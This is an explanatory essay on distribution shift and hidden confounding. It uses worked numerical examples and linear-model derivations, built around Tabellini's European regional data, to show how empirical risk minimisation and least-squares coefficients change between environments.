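# Why ordinary risk minimisation fails in new environments when hidden confounders affect both inputs and outcomes

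## Environments, risk minimisation and hidden confounding

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to fit a predictive model, chooses the model with the smallest average error on past cases. Ordinary least-squares regression and many other methods in statistics and machine learning work this way. The chosen model can be the best available predictor in the setting that supplied the data but predict poorly in a new one. One common cause is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the model's inputs and the outcome, and whose distribution differs between places or periods.

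Tabellini's *Culture and Institutions* (2005), for example, uses data on 69 regions in eight western European countries to study whether culture affects prosperity. The outcome is output per head in the late 1990s, as a percentage of the European Union average. The culture measures come from 1990s opinion polls that asked, for instance, whether most people can be trusted. The data also include school enrolment in 1960, the literacy rate at the end of the nineteenth century, the quality of political institutions between 1600 and 1850, and urbanisation around 1850, measured as the share of a region's people living in cities of more than 30,000.

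Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, turned these data into a prediction problem. Suppose an analyst has output figures only for historically rural regions, where urbanisation was below 2 per cent, and wants a linear formula that predicts output in regions where it was above 10 per cent. Urbanisation plausibly affects both the formula's inputs and the output it predicts. Large towns probably changed the attitudes that the culture polls measure. They also seem to have given a region a lasting economic lead, since Tabellini found that urbanisation in 1850 was associated with higher output in the 1990s even after allowing for country, schooling and culture. Some of the association between culture and output in the rural data may therefore be due to urbanisation, and there is no reason to expect that part to be the same size in urban regions.

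Urbanisation is only partly hidden, because this dataset includes a crude measure of it. Within the rural sample, that measure ranges only from zero to 2 per cent, which gives a regression little variation to use. Nobody recorded most of what came with large towns, so Dharmakeerthi and colleagues treat urbanisation as one component of a wider, unobserved variable.

Tabellini's causal conclusion is disputed. It relies on literacy and institutions as instruments, meaning variables that shift culture and are related to output only through culture. *Does Culture Cause Economic Development?* (2012) argues that literacy is an invalid instrument and institutions a weak one. An analyst can predict output from culture without knowing whether culture causes it, but the objection still matters because an instrument can be invalid through a link with unobserved causes of output. If literacy is invalid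 for this reason, it is a doubtful candidate for a covariate that hidden causes do not affect.

### Risk, and what minimising it guarantees

An environment e is a setting with its own joint distribution P_e(X, Y) of the covariates X (the observed inputs) and the outcome Y. It may be a type of region, a hospital or a period. The analyst trains the model in the source environment S for use in the target environment T. Here the source is rural Europe and the target is urban Europe.

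The risk of a predictor in an environment is its average loss there. For a linear predictor with coefficients b and squared loss, the risk is

R_e(b) = E_e[(Y − bX)²],

where E_e is the average over P_e, and bX stands for b₁X₁ + … + b_dX_d when there are d covariates. Nobody can compute this number exactly, because nobody knows P_e. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, states the usual way round the problem: replace the risk by its average over the n training cases,

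(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − bxᵢ)²,

and choose the b that makes this average smallest. That is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and with squared loss and a linear predictor it is ordinary least squares. If the training cases come from several environments, plain ERM pools them and ignores which case came from where.

A sampling theorem justifies ERM. As the number of cases grows, the risk of the chosen predictor approaches the lowest risk in its class, provided that the training average converges to the true risk for every predictor in the class at once. For yes-or-no outcomes, Vapnik gives an explicit bound. With high probability, the true error rate is at most the training error rate plus a margin that shrinks as the sample grows relative to the richness of the class. The bound holds for any distribution, but only if inputs keep coming from one fixed P(X) and outcomes keep following one fixed P(Y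 given X). More rural data therefore brings the analyst closer to the best rural predictor, but the bound doesn't guarantee anything about that predictor's error rate in urban regions.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the target risk as the source risk plus the change in risk due to the change in distribution. Classical theory addresses only how well a sample estimates the source risk, and a larger source sample does not remove the second term.

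In the regional example, no training region has urbanisation above 2 per cent and every target region has more than 10, so the source data contain no case from the range where the model must work. Two possible Europes could agree on every rural region and differ on every urban one. Their training data would be identical, so any method would return the same predictor for both, and it would be wrong in at least one. Zhao proves this for any target that puts weight where the source has none. The problem is ill-posed until one assumes some relation between source and target, as Chen and Bühlmann (2020) point out in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, so the useful disagreements are about which relation to assume.

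### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution of X and Y factors as P(X) times P(Y given X) or as P(Y) times P(X given Y). The usual names for distribution shifts refer to these factors.

| Shift | What differs between environments | What the pure form holds fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of X | The distribution of Y given X | A model built on younger patients goes into use on older ones |
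| Label shift | The distribution of Y | The distribution of X given Y | A disease is more common at one hospital than at another, with the same symptoms at both |
| Concept shift | The distribution of Y given X | The distribution of X | Two states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households qualify in one and not in the other |

The medical examples come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), and the food-stamp example is adapted from *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025). The two papers use the names of shifts differently, which causes confusion. *A Causal Framework* uses each name only when nothing else changes, so covariate shift implies a stable relation between inputs and outcome. *When Shift Happens* uses covariate shift for any change in the distribution of X,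 whatever else changes. The broad sense is more convenient when several distributions change together, with the word "pure" added when only one does.

Concept shift worsens a fitted model's predictions the most. With squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of Y given X. If that mean changes between environments, the best rule changes too, so even a model that fits the source environment perfectly has learned the wrong rule for the new one.

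All these names describe distributions without specifying what caused the change. Butler and colleagues point out that the distribution of Y given X can change because the process that produces Y has changed, because a hidden confounder has a new distribution, or because different people end up in the data. These causes may look the same statistically but need different remedies. Telling them apart requires a description of how the data come about.

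### Equations that produce the data

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a structural causal model (SCM) as a sequence of assignments that generates a joint distribution from independent noise variables. Each variable has one assignment, which computes it from its direct causes and its own noise term. Drawing all the noise terms and then working through the assignments in order, causes before effects, produces the data for one region. The noise terms represent exogenous factors, which are influences from outside the system that the modeller does not try to explain. The assignments have a direction. If schooling appears in the assignment for output, changing schooling changes output, but changing output from outside does not affect schooling.

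In a linear SCM, each variable is assigned a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Chen and Bühlmann use this simplification because it allows exact comparisons between methods, and they treat more complicated problems as extensions of it.

An intervention replaces the assignment of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The new assignment may have a different function, different causes or a different noise distribution (*Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, 2021). One SCM therefore describes a family of distributions, one for each intervention. This makes it suitable for studying environments, because the source and target can be two members of the same family.

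That use depends on an assumption that *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) calls the autonomy of causal mechanisms. If someone manipulates X from outside, the mechanism that produces Y from X stays the same. Applied to environments, the assumption is that the distributions of some causes differ between rural and urban regions but the equations are the same. An extra unit of schooling then adds the same amount to output in both, other things equal. The assumption is false in the food-stamp example, because the eligibility rule is part of the mechanism that produces the outcome, and the rule differs by state.

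A confounder is a variable that causes both X and Y. It is hidden if the dataset does not record it. A hidden confounder causes endogeneity, a correlation between the covariates and the error term of a regression. Suppose the analyst regresses output on culture alone. The error term then contains everything else that affects output, including the direct effect of urbanisation. Because urbanisation also affects culture, culture is correlated with the error term, and the least squares coefficient on culture includes some of the effect of urbanisation.

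This biases estimates of culture's effect on output, but it helps when the aim is only to predict output in rural regions. Culture carries information about an unrecorded influence, and a model that uses this information makes smaller errors there. ERM will therefore use it, which becomes harmful when the environment changes.

### The linear model and its graph

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues put these ingredients into two equations. In slightly different letters from theirs, they are

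Y = βX + γH + ε

X = ΘZ + ΔH + W

| Symbol | Meaning | In the regional example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The observed covariates, d in number | Schooling, literacy, institutions, culture, urbanisation |
| Y | The outcome | Output per head |
| H | The hidden confounder, with one or more components | Urbanisation and what came with it |
| Z | The stable latent source: unobserved causes of X, independent of H, with the same distribution in every environment | Old political history that shaped institutions |
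| W | Covariate noise, the part of X that comes from neither Z nor H | Local accidents that altered schooling or attitudes |
| ε | Outcome noise | Everything else that moved output |
| β | The direct effect of each covariate on Y | The gain in output from more schooling, with H held fixed |
| γ | Confounding strength, the effect of H on Y that bypasses X | The economic lead that large towns gave directly |
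| Θ, Δ | The weights with which Z and H enter each covariate | Large entries of Δ for culture, small ones for institutions |

When X or H has several components, βX and γH are sums of products, with one product per component. Θ and Δ are matrices with one row per covariate.

The four sources of variation, H, Z, W and ε, are independent of one another, and Z, W and ε have mean zero. The noise W has the same variance, τ² > 0, in every covariate and is uncorrelated between covariates. It obscures the effect of H on X, so the covariates do not determine H exactly.

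Only the distribution of H depends on the environment. Its second moment, Λ_e = E_e[HHᵀ], the average of H times its transpose, is the feature that will matter. For a single confounder, this is the number λ_e = E_e[H²], which equals the squared mean of H plus its variance. λ_e is therefore larger in region types with more of H on average or a wider spread of H.

The model's graph has four arrows: Z → X, H → X, X → Y and H → Y. The noise W enters at X and ε at Y, and the environment acts only on H. H therefore affects the outcome Y both directly and through the covariates X.

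Confounding requires both arrows from H. Without the arrow from H to Y (γ = 0), the model reduces to pure covariate shift, where the distribution of X differs between environments but the distribution of Y given X does not, and least squares can recover β from source data. Without the arrow from H to X (Δ = 0), H only adds variation to the outcome that is unrelated to the covariates, so there is no endogeneity.

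Z behaves much like an instrument because it shifts the covariates, is unrelated to the confounder H and affects Y only through X. Observing Z would let us estimate β despite the confounding. Z is unobserved in this model, so we can at most hope that some covariates, or combinations of them, depend on Z and hardly at all on H. In the regional data, institutions are the natural candidate.

### What the analyst knows about the target

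In domain adaptation, the analyst has pairs (X, Y) from the source and covariates from the target, but not the target outcomes. In the regional problem, this means knowing the schooling and culture of the urban regions but not their output. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues work in this setting. In domain generalisation, the analyst has no data from the target before the model is used. The analyst typically has several source environments instead, with each case labelled by environment, and must judge from the differences among them what might differ in the target. Privacy law or a lack of time and computing power can rule out adaptation even where target data exist, as Butler and colleagues note for hospitals.

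Target covariates alone show how far P(X) has changed, but they cannot show whether P(Y | X) has changed too, since two targets with the same P(X) may differ in P(Y | X). The linear model connects the two changes because only the distribution of H differs between environments. Any difference in the second moments of X must therefore come from H, which also affects the outcome.

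## How a change in one hidden variable shifts both the inputs and the prediction rule

In the linear model, only the distribution of H differs between environments. This changes both the distribution of the inputs and the best rule for predicting the outcome from them, and the reason does not depend on linearity.

Suppose H takes a few distinct values h, such as "had large towns in 1850" and "had none". The distribution of the outcome among cases with inputs x is an average over the values that H might have:

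P_e(y | x) = Σ_h P_e(h | x) · P(y | x, h).

The second factor, P(y | x, h), is the mechanism that produces the outcome from its causes. It has no subscript e because, by assumption, it is the same in every environment. The first factor is the best guess about the confounder that the inputs allow, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

P_e(h | x) = P(x | h) · P_e(h) / P_e(x), where P_e(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P_e(h).

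P_e(h) appears in both expressions. If it changes, some inputs become more common and others rarer, and the same inputs become evidence for a different value of H. In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025) start from the same average and conclude that neither the covariate-shift nor the label-shift assumption suits this situation.

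*Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) describes two hospitals that treat the same subgroups of patients in different proportions. Nobody records the subgroups, which may differ in income or access to care. The relation between a patient's record and the outcome can differ between subgroups, so the same record may call for a different prediction at the second hospital.

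### A worked example

Let H = 1 if a region had large towns in 1850, X = 1 if a poll finds high trust there, and Y = 1 if the region is prosperous today. All the numbers are invented. A region with large towns has high trust with probability 0.75, and a region without them with probability 0.25. The probability of prosperity depends on both:

| | No large towns (H = 0) | Large towns (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
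| Low trust (X = 0) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| High trust (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

These probabilities hold everywhere. The only difference is that a quarter of the source regions had large towns, compared with three quarters of the target regions.

Of every 400 source regions, 100 had large towns and 300 had none. In each group, 75 regions have high trust. Half of the 150 high-trust regions therefore had large towns, so the probability that a high-trust region is prosperous is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Only 25 of the 250 low-trust regions had large towns, so the probability that a low-trust region is prosperous is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35. The same steps give the target column.

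| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Large towns, P(H = 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| High trust, P(X = 1) | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Large towns, given high trust | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Large towns, given low trust | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prosperous, given high trust | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Prosperous, given low trust | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Prosperous, P(Y = 1) | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| High trust, given prosperous | 0.53 | 0.72 |

In the source, an analyst who has to call each region prosperous or not does best by following the poll. In the target, even low-trust regions are more often prosperous than not, so the best rule is to call every region prosperous. The old rule's error rate falls from 35 to 30 per cent because prosperity is now easier to guess. But the best rule's error rate would be only 26 per cent, so an analyst who watched only the old rule's error rate would not notice that a better rule was available.

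In both environments, the probability of being prosperous is 0.30 higher for high-trust regions than for low-trust ones, three times the 0.10 that trust adds with H held fixed. The two gaps are equal only because the shares of regions with large towns, a quarter and three quarters, add up to one. If half the regions had large towns, the gap would be 0.35, and if all of them did, it would be 0.10.

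The standard correction for covariate shift does not help here. It weights each source case by P_T(x)/P_S(x), so that the weighted source has the same proportion of high-trust regions as the target. But 65 per cent of the high-trust regions in the weighted source are still prosperous, so fitting the weighted data gives the same wrong rule as before. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues make the same point about their linear model.

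The weights have to apply to the hidden groups instead. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the formula

P_T(y | x) ∝ Σ_h P(y | x, h) · P_S(h | x) · P_T(h)/P_S(h).

For a low-trust region, the source guesses are 0.1 for large towns and 0.9 for none. Multiplying them by 3 and 1/3 respectively makes them equal, which gives the correct prediction of 0.55. An analyst who had recorded H in the source could find these weights using only the inputs from the target. High-trust regions make up 0.625 of the target, so the share q of regions with large towns must satisfy 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.625, which gives q = 0.75. An analyst who has never recorded H can neither find the weights nor apply them.

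### Removing the arrows

The variables that H affects determine which distributions change. Reddy and colleagues attribute the common types of shift to the position of one unobserved variable, and the table adds a case in which H affects only the outcome.

| Arrows | P(X) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H → X → Y | changes | fixed | changes | Pure covariate shift |
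| H → Y → X | changes | changes | fixed | Pure label shift |
| H → Y ← X | fixed | changes | changes | Pure concept shift |
| H → X → Y and H → Y | changes | changes | changes | All of them together |

If H affects only X, the mechanism P(y | x, h) is the same for every h, so it factors out of the sum. The guess about H still changes but no longer affects the prediction. In the example, the probability of prosperity would be 0.3 at low trust and 0.4 at high trust, whatever share of regions had large towns.

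In label shift, Y causes X rather than the reverse, as when a disease produces symptoms. P(Y given X) changes here too. For example, a patient with a cough is more likely to have influenza in January than in July. But the analyst only needs to know how common the disease has become to correct the prediction rule.

The target inputs can sometimes rule out pure label shift. In the example, 53 per cent of prosperous source regions have high trust, and the share is lower among the other source regions. If only the share of prosperous regions had changed, at most 53 per cent of target regions could have high trust, but 62.5 per cent do. The target inputs alone can't rule out pure covariate shift, because it allows any distribution of X.

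When H affects Y but not X, a shift in H can't be detected from the inputs. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) works through a linear case. In the notation used here, if the mean of H rises from 0 to δ, the average outcome at x moves from βx to βx + γδ, while the distribution of X does not change. The trust example behaves similarly with the arrow from H to X removed, and the probability of prosperity rises by 0.25 at both levels of trust. Because there is no confounding, the estimated effect of trust is correct in both environments, but a model trained in the first environment makes predictions that are all too low in the second.

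The type of shift in the last row of the table received little attention for a long time. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tied each type of shift to a causal direction, so that covariate shift could occur only where X causes Y, and label shift only where Y causes X. They listed joint changes in P(X) and P(Y given X) for completeness, but set these aside as rarer than the other shifts and, in their view, "impossible to solve".

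Neither reason applies well to this problem. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in Y given X as prevalent in tabular data, such as records of households or patients, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Joint changes may be rare in image recognition, where people label the same picture the same way everywhere. Adaptation is impossible if P(X) and P(Y given X) can change in unrelated ways, because the target inputs then carry no information about the target rule. But a hidden confounder links the two changes. In the example, both follow from one number, the share of regions that had large towns.

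Prediction rules can be compared only on inputs that occur in both environments. Here, both levels of trust do, so each conditional probability in the source has a counterpart in the target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when some inputs occur in only one environment, as with the urbanisation figures in Tabellini's data.

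### What stays the same, and why the data do not show it

Despite the shift, the joint distribution of trust and prosperity among regions that had large towns is the same in the source and the target, and likewise among regions that had none. In symbols, P_S(X, Y | H) = P_T(X, Y | H). Reddy and colleagues call a shift with this property a stable confounding shift, and note that the invariance does not appear in the observed data because H is unobserved. Without H, the analyst cannot sort the regions into the two groups and sees only a mixture in unknown proportions.

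The same mixture can have quite different explanations. In a second, hypothetical Europe, large towns affect trust as before but have no effect of their own on prosperity. A region there is prosperous with probability 0.65 at high trust and 0.35 at low trust, whatever its history. The source data and target inputs have the same distributions as in the first Europe. Yet the source rule remains correct in the second Europe's target, while in the first Europe's target it is wrong by 0.20 at both levels of trust. An analyst with only labelled source data and unlabelled target data therefore cannot tell which Europe this is, however much data there is.

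Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, build a theory on this ambiguity. They use "abduction" for inferring the hidden variable from the inputs, P_e(h | x), and "deduction" for predicting the outcome from the inputs and the hidden variable, P(y | x, h).

In the main example, people answer moral questions. One question is about a scientist who needs to test an intelligence drug on a volunteer, at the risk of permanent mental impairment. A consequentialist, who cares only about outcomes, may approve the test, while a deontologist, who holds that nobody may use a person as a means, will probably refuse. The hidden variable is the respondent's position on three moral axes like this one. Each axis has three positions, which gives 27 possible profiles.

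People also choose which questions to engage with. Questions about freedom or pleasure draw individualists, and questions about duty or promises draw people who put rules and the group first. The wording of a question is therefore evidence about who answered it. A model that predicts answers from questions combines two steps: abduction, which infers who would have answered the question, and deduction, which predicts what such a person would say. On a second panel with a different mix of values, the deduction step still holds because a person with given values gives the same answer to a given question, but the abduction step does not, because the mix of people answering each question has changed.

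Source data fix only the sum over h of the products of the two factors. The 0.65 for high-trust regions could be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, a flat 0.65 in both groups, or many other combinations. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that a valid factorisation exists for any hidden variable, even an invented one. They call the constraint on the two factors entanglement, meaning that a change to one forces a compensating change to the other. They work out which target rules remain possible without separating the factors, by assuming that deduction is the same everywhere and making further assumptions about the form of both factors. Their algorithm then looks for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over those rules, which helps far more on a synthetic image test than on real images.

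Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also simulated three panels. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 680 ethical dilemmas under instructions that described each profile, which gave 14,000 records per panel. Only the mix of profiles differed between panels, yet the share of answers in one of the two response categories was about 46, 25 and 34 per cent. This illustrates how far a change of mix alone can move the answers. It is not evidence that real panels share a constant deduction step, because that step was built into the simulation.

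Constant deduction can also fail when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose the hidden variable records only whether a region had large towns, but ports did better than inland towns. Among low-trust regions with large towns, let those with a port be prosperous with probability 0.9 and those with only inland towns with probability 0.7. If the two kinds of region are equally common, the average probability is 0.8. If regions with ports make up four fifths of this group in the target, the average is 0.86, even though towns still produce prosperity in the same way. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim state that, in general, a constant mechanism guarantees constant deduction only if the categories of the hidden variable capture everything about it that matters for the outcome, given the inputs.

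### A shifted confounder or a changed mechanism

P(Y given X) can also change because P(y | x, h) itself has changed, as with the eligibility rules for food stamps.

A change that affects prosperity directly can produce the same prediction rule as a shift in H. In the source environment, a quarter of the regions had large towns. Suppose a new subsidy helps the other regions, raising their probability of prosperity from 0.4 to 0.8 at high trust and from 0.3 to about 0.52 at low trust. The overall probability of prosperity becomes 0.85 at high trust and 0.55 at low trust, the same as after the shift in H. The only observable difference in the inputs is that the share of high-trust regions stays at 37.5 per cent. This is useful but weak evidence about which change occurred, because something unrelated may have changed the level of trust at the same time.

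A distribution shift is easy to diagnose when the right variables have been recorded. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of a service where user activity and the demographic mix both change. If activity within each demographic group is stable, the new mix explains the change in overall activity. If nobody had recorded demographics, the same data would look like a change in behaviour. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), when there are no unobserved confounders, an analyst has to adjust for the variables relevant to the underlying process before interpreting a shift in a conditional distribution as a change in that process.

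Data from many environments can partly make up for a missing variable. Nanavati and colleagues distinguish an intrinsic shift, which is a change in how a variable depends on all its true causes, from an observed shift, which is a change in how it depends on the recorded ones. They assume that intrinsic shifts are rare and occur independently across variables. A shift in a hidden confounder is then easier to detect, because all the variables it affects show observed shifts in the same environments. Their algorithm tests each variable for observed shifts between each pair of environments and looks for variables whose shifts coincide.

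Coinciding changes can also result from selection, where the chance that a case enters the data depends on its values. Selection disturbs the recorded causes of the selected variable as well, whereas a confounder disturbs only the variables it directly affects. The algorithm uses this difference to distinguish them, so it needs variables upstream of X that do not change. If only X and Y are recorded and both change together, it would report selection even if the true cause were a confounder. The independence assumption can also fail. For example, a government may change its eligibility rules because the population has changed, so that a mechanism change and a confounder shift occur together.

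Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) find a similar limit using a different approach in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*. They study a treatment, an outcome and a hidden confounder, where the treatment has the same effect in every environment. If only one part of the data-generating process varies between environments, their procedure can detect which part. But if the distributions of both the confounder and the treatment's own noise vary, the data no longer determine the effect.

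Real shifts may well mix the two kinds. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim discuss PACS, a benchmark for recognising the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They argue that drawing style is partly a confounder and partly determines the label, since an outline that looks like one object in a sketch may look like another in a photograph.

A confounder shift needs a different remedy from a change in the eligibility rules. After a confounder shift, the source still contains cases of every kind found in the target, provided each value of H occurs in both. A quarter of the rural regions in the example had large towns, so the source data contain the information needed to predict for such regions. The difficulty is identifying those regions and deciding how heavily to weight them. After a change in the eligibility rules, no household in the old data received a decision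 under the new ones. Reweighting the old cases cannot supply that information, so someone has to read the new rules or collect outcomes under them.

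## How the least-squares coefficient depends on the environment

In the trust example, the share of regions with large towns determined both the inputs and the best prediction rule. The confounder's second moment Λ_e does the same in the linear model, and a short derivation gives its exact effect on the least-squares coefficient.

### Deriving the coefficient

With unlimited data from environment e, least squares finds the coefficients b that minimise the risk R_e(b) = E_e[(Y − bX)²]. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the prediction error multiplied by X averages to zero. Solving for b gives

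b_e = Σ_e⁻¹ E_e[XY], where Σ_e = E_e[XXᵀ].

Σ_e is the second-moment matrix of the covariates. In the matrix formulas, b, β and γ are columns of numbers.

The next step is to replace Y with the equation that produces it:

E_e[XY] = Σ_e β + E_e[XHᵀ]γ + E_e[Xε].

The last term is zero because the outcome noise ε has mean zero and is independent of everything that makes up X. In the middle term, X = ΘZ + ΔH + W. Z and W also have mean zero and are independent of H, so their products with H average to zero, even if H itself has a non-zero mean. Only ΔH contributes, so E_e[XHᵀ] = ΔΛ_e. Therefore

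b_e = β + Σ_e⁻¹ΔΛ_e γ,

which is the formula that Dharmakeerthi and colleagues give. The first term is the direct effect. The second is the part of the confounder's effect on Y that least squares attributes to X. It depends on the environment through Λ_e, which also appears inside Σ_e, since Σ_e = ΘE[ZZᵀ]Θᵀ + ΔΛ_eΔᵀ + τ²I.

The formula is easiest to read with one covariate and one confounder, where X = H + W. Then Σ_e is the single number λ_e + τ², and

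b_e = β + γ · λ_e/(λ_e + τ²).

The fraction is the share of X's second moment that comes from the confounder. It is also the slope of the best linear guess at H from X, so it plays the same role as P_e(h | x) in the trust example. If the stable source Z also contributed to this covariate, its second moment would add to the denominator, as more noise would.

### A running example

Let β = 1, γ = 2 and τ² = 1, and let the outcome noise have variance 1. The equations are

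X = H + W

Y = X + 2H + ε,

where H, W and ε are independent normal variables with mean zero. The second moment of H is 1 in the source and 9 in the target, so the confounder's standard deviation is three times as large there. X could be a region's trust score and H its urban past, each as a deviation from the average. The numbers are invented.

In the source, E[X²] = 1 + 1 = 2 and E[XY] = E[X²] + 2E[XH] = 2 + 2 = 4, so the slope is 4/2 = 2. In the target, E[X²] = 9 + 1 = 10 and E[XY] = 10 + 18 = 28, so the slope is 2.8.

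| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment of H | 1 | 9 |
| Second moment of X | 2 | 10 |
| Best guess at H, given X | 0.5X | 0.9X |
| Least-squares slope | 2 | 2.8 |
| Direct effect of X | 1 | 1 |

For a region with X = 3, the best guess in the source is that H is 1.5, which gives a prediction of 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. In the target, where H varies much more than the noise, the best guess is 2.7 and the prediction is 8.4. Both predictions use the same equation for Y and differ only in how much of the high X is attributed to H.

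The slope can even have the opposite sign to the direct effect. With γ = −2, the slope is 0 in the source and −0.8 in the target, although raising X by one unit with H held fixed raises Y by one unit in both.

### Omitted-variable bias

Econometricians call the second term of the formula omitted-variable bias. For linear models, *Long Story Short* (2021) defines it as the difference between the coefficients from a "short" regression, which uses only the observed variables, and a "long" one, which also includes the unobserved variables. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the short coefficient equals the long coefficient plus a product: the omitted variable's coefficient in the long regression multiplied by the coefficient from regressing the omitted variable on the included ones. The textbook traces this result to a 1938 paper by William Cochran, and a special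 case of it to Ronald Fisher's 1925 work.

In the running example, regressing Y on both X and H would give coefficients of 1 on X and 2 on H in either environment. Regressing H on X gives a coefficient of 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target. Omitting H therefore biases the coefficient on X by 2 × 0.5 = 1 in the source and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in the target.

Analysts usually worry about this bias because they want to estimate the direct effect. Another textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), discusses it for observational studies, where treated and untreated units may differ in unmeasured ways. A slope of 2 is wrong as an estimate of the treatment effect if the true effect is 1.

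For prediction in the source, however, 2 is the best slope, because X carries information about H. In the target, the source slope differs from the best slope by 0.8, the difference between the biases in the two environments. If the bias were the same in both environments, however large, the source slope would also be the best one in the target.

### When the slope moves

Subtracting the source slope from the target slope gives

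b_T − b_S = γτ²(λ_T − λ_S) / [(λ_S + τ²)(λ_T + τ²)].

In the running example, this is 2 × 1 × 8 / (2 × 10) = 0.8. The slope changes only if all three factors in the numerator are non-zero.

If γ = 0, the case of pure covariate shift, the slope is 1 in every environment, even though the second moment of X still rises from 2 to 10.

If τ² = 0, then X equals H and the slope is β + γ = 3 in both environments. The omitted-variable bias is then 2, the largest it can be in this example, but there is no concept shift, because X determines H exactly and a change in the distribution of H doesn't change the prediction of H from X. Concept shift therefore requires that X determine H only imperfectly. If X is so noisy that it carries almost no information about H, the slope is close to the direct effect in both environments. The shift is largest at the intermediate value τ² = √(λ_S λ_T), which is 3 here.

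| Noise variance τ² | Source slope | Target slope | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 2.98 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.15 |

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an unobserved cause affects the outcome and an observed covariate reflects that cause "only with noise". When the average of the unobserved cause changes, the expected outcome given any subset of the covariates also changes.

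A change in the mean of H has a slightly different effect if the model includes an intercept, as most regressions do. Suppose H has mean μ_e and variance v_e. The fitted slope is then β + γv_e/(v_e + τ²), and the intercept is γτ²μ_e/(v_e + τ²). A change in the mean alone shifts the line up or down, while a change in the variance alters its slope. Without an intercept, the slope depends on both the mean and the variance, which is why the formula for b_e contains the second moment rather than the variance. If τ² = 0, neither change moves the line.

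The slope always lies between β and β + γ, and it is most sensitive to changes in λ_e when the confounder varies little. In the running example, raising λ_e from 0 to 1 increases the slope from 1 to 2, while raising it from 9 to any larger number adds less than 0.2. If the linear model holds, a source like rural Europe, where urbanisation hardly varies, is a risky place to estimate a slope for use elsewhere.

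These limits also help explain a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, in which the mean of a hidden confounder differs widely between environments. Y rises with X within each environment but falls with X in a regression that pools them all. The formula gives this pattern when γ is negative and larger in size than β. For instance, let β = 1, γ = −2 and τ² = 1, and let H have variance 0.25 within each environment. The slope in each is then 0.6. If the environment means of H have variance 9, H has variance 9.25 in the pooled data, and the pooled slope is about −0.8, which is further from the direct effect of 1.

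### Several confounders

Proposition 1 of Dharmakeerthi and colleagues extends the result to any number of confounders. It has four premises.

| Premise | What it does |
|---|---|
| Z, W and ε have mean zero | Removes their products with H from the derivation |
| W has the same variance τ² > 0 in every covariate and is uncorrelated between covariates | Guarantees that exactly one b minimises the risk, and prevents X from revealing H exactly |
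| The columns of Θ and Δ are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles | Ensures that Z and H enter X along separate directions |
| Λ_S differs from Λ_T | Supplies the change in environment |

The conclusion is that there is some γ for which b_S and b_T differ.

The proof simplifies the coefficient formula. Because the columns are orthonormal, ΘᵀΔ = 0 and ΔᵀΔ = I. Multiplying Σ_e by Δ therefore removes the term with Z and leaves Σ_eΔ = Δ(Λ_e + τ²I). It follows that Σ_e⁻¹Δ = Δ(Λ_e + τ²I)⁻¹, and the coefficient becomes

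b_e = β + Δγ − τ²Δ(Λ_e + τ²I)⁻¹γ.

Only the last term depends on the environment. Subtracting gives

b_T − b_S = τ²Δ[(Λ_S + τ²I)⁻¹ − (Λ_T + τ²I)⁻¹]γ.

If Λ_S and Λ_T differ, the matrix in square brackets is not zero, so it maps at least one γ to a non-zero vector. Multiplying by Δ does not change that vector's length, so the difference is non-zero for that γ.

The coefficients can change for some γ without changing for every γ. Suppose H has two components, the size of a region's towns and the extent of its mining, and the average of their product is zero in both environments. If only the second moment of mining changes, and mining has no direct effect on output, the coefficients stay the same. But if the two components are correlated, the change in mining can alter the coefficients even without a direct effect, because it changes the best linear prediction of town size from the covariates.

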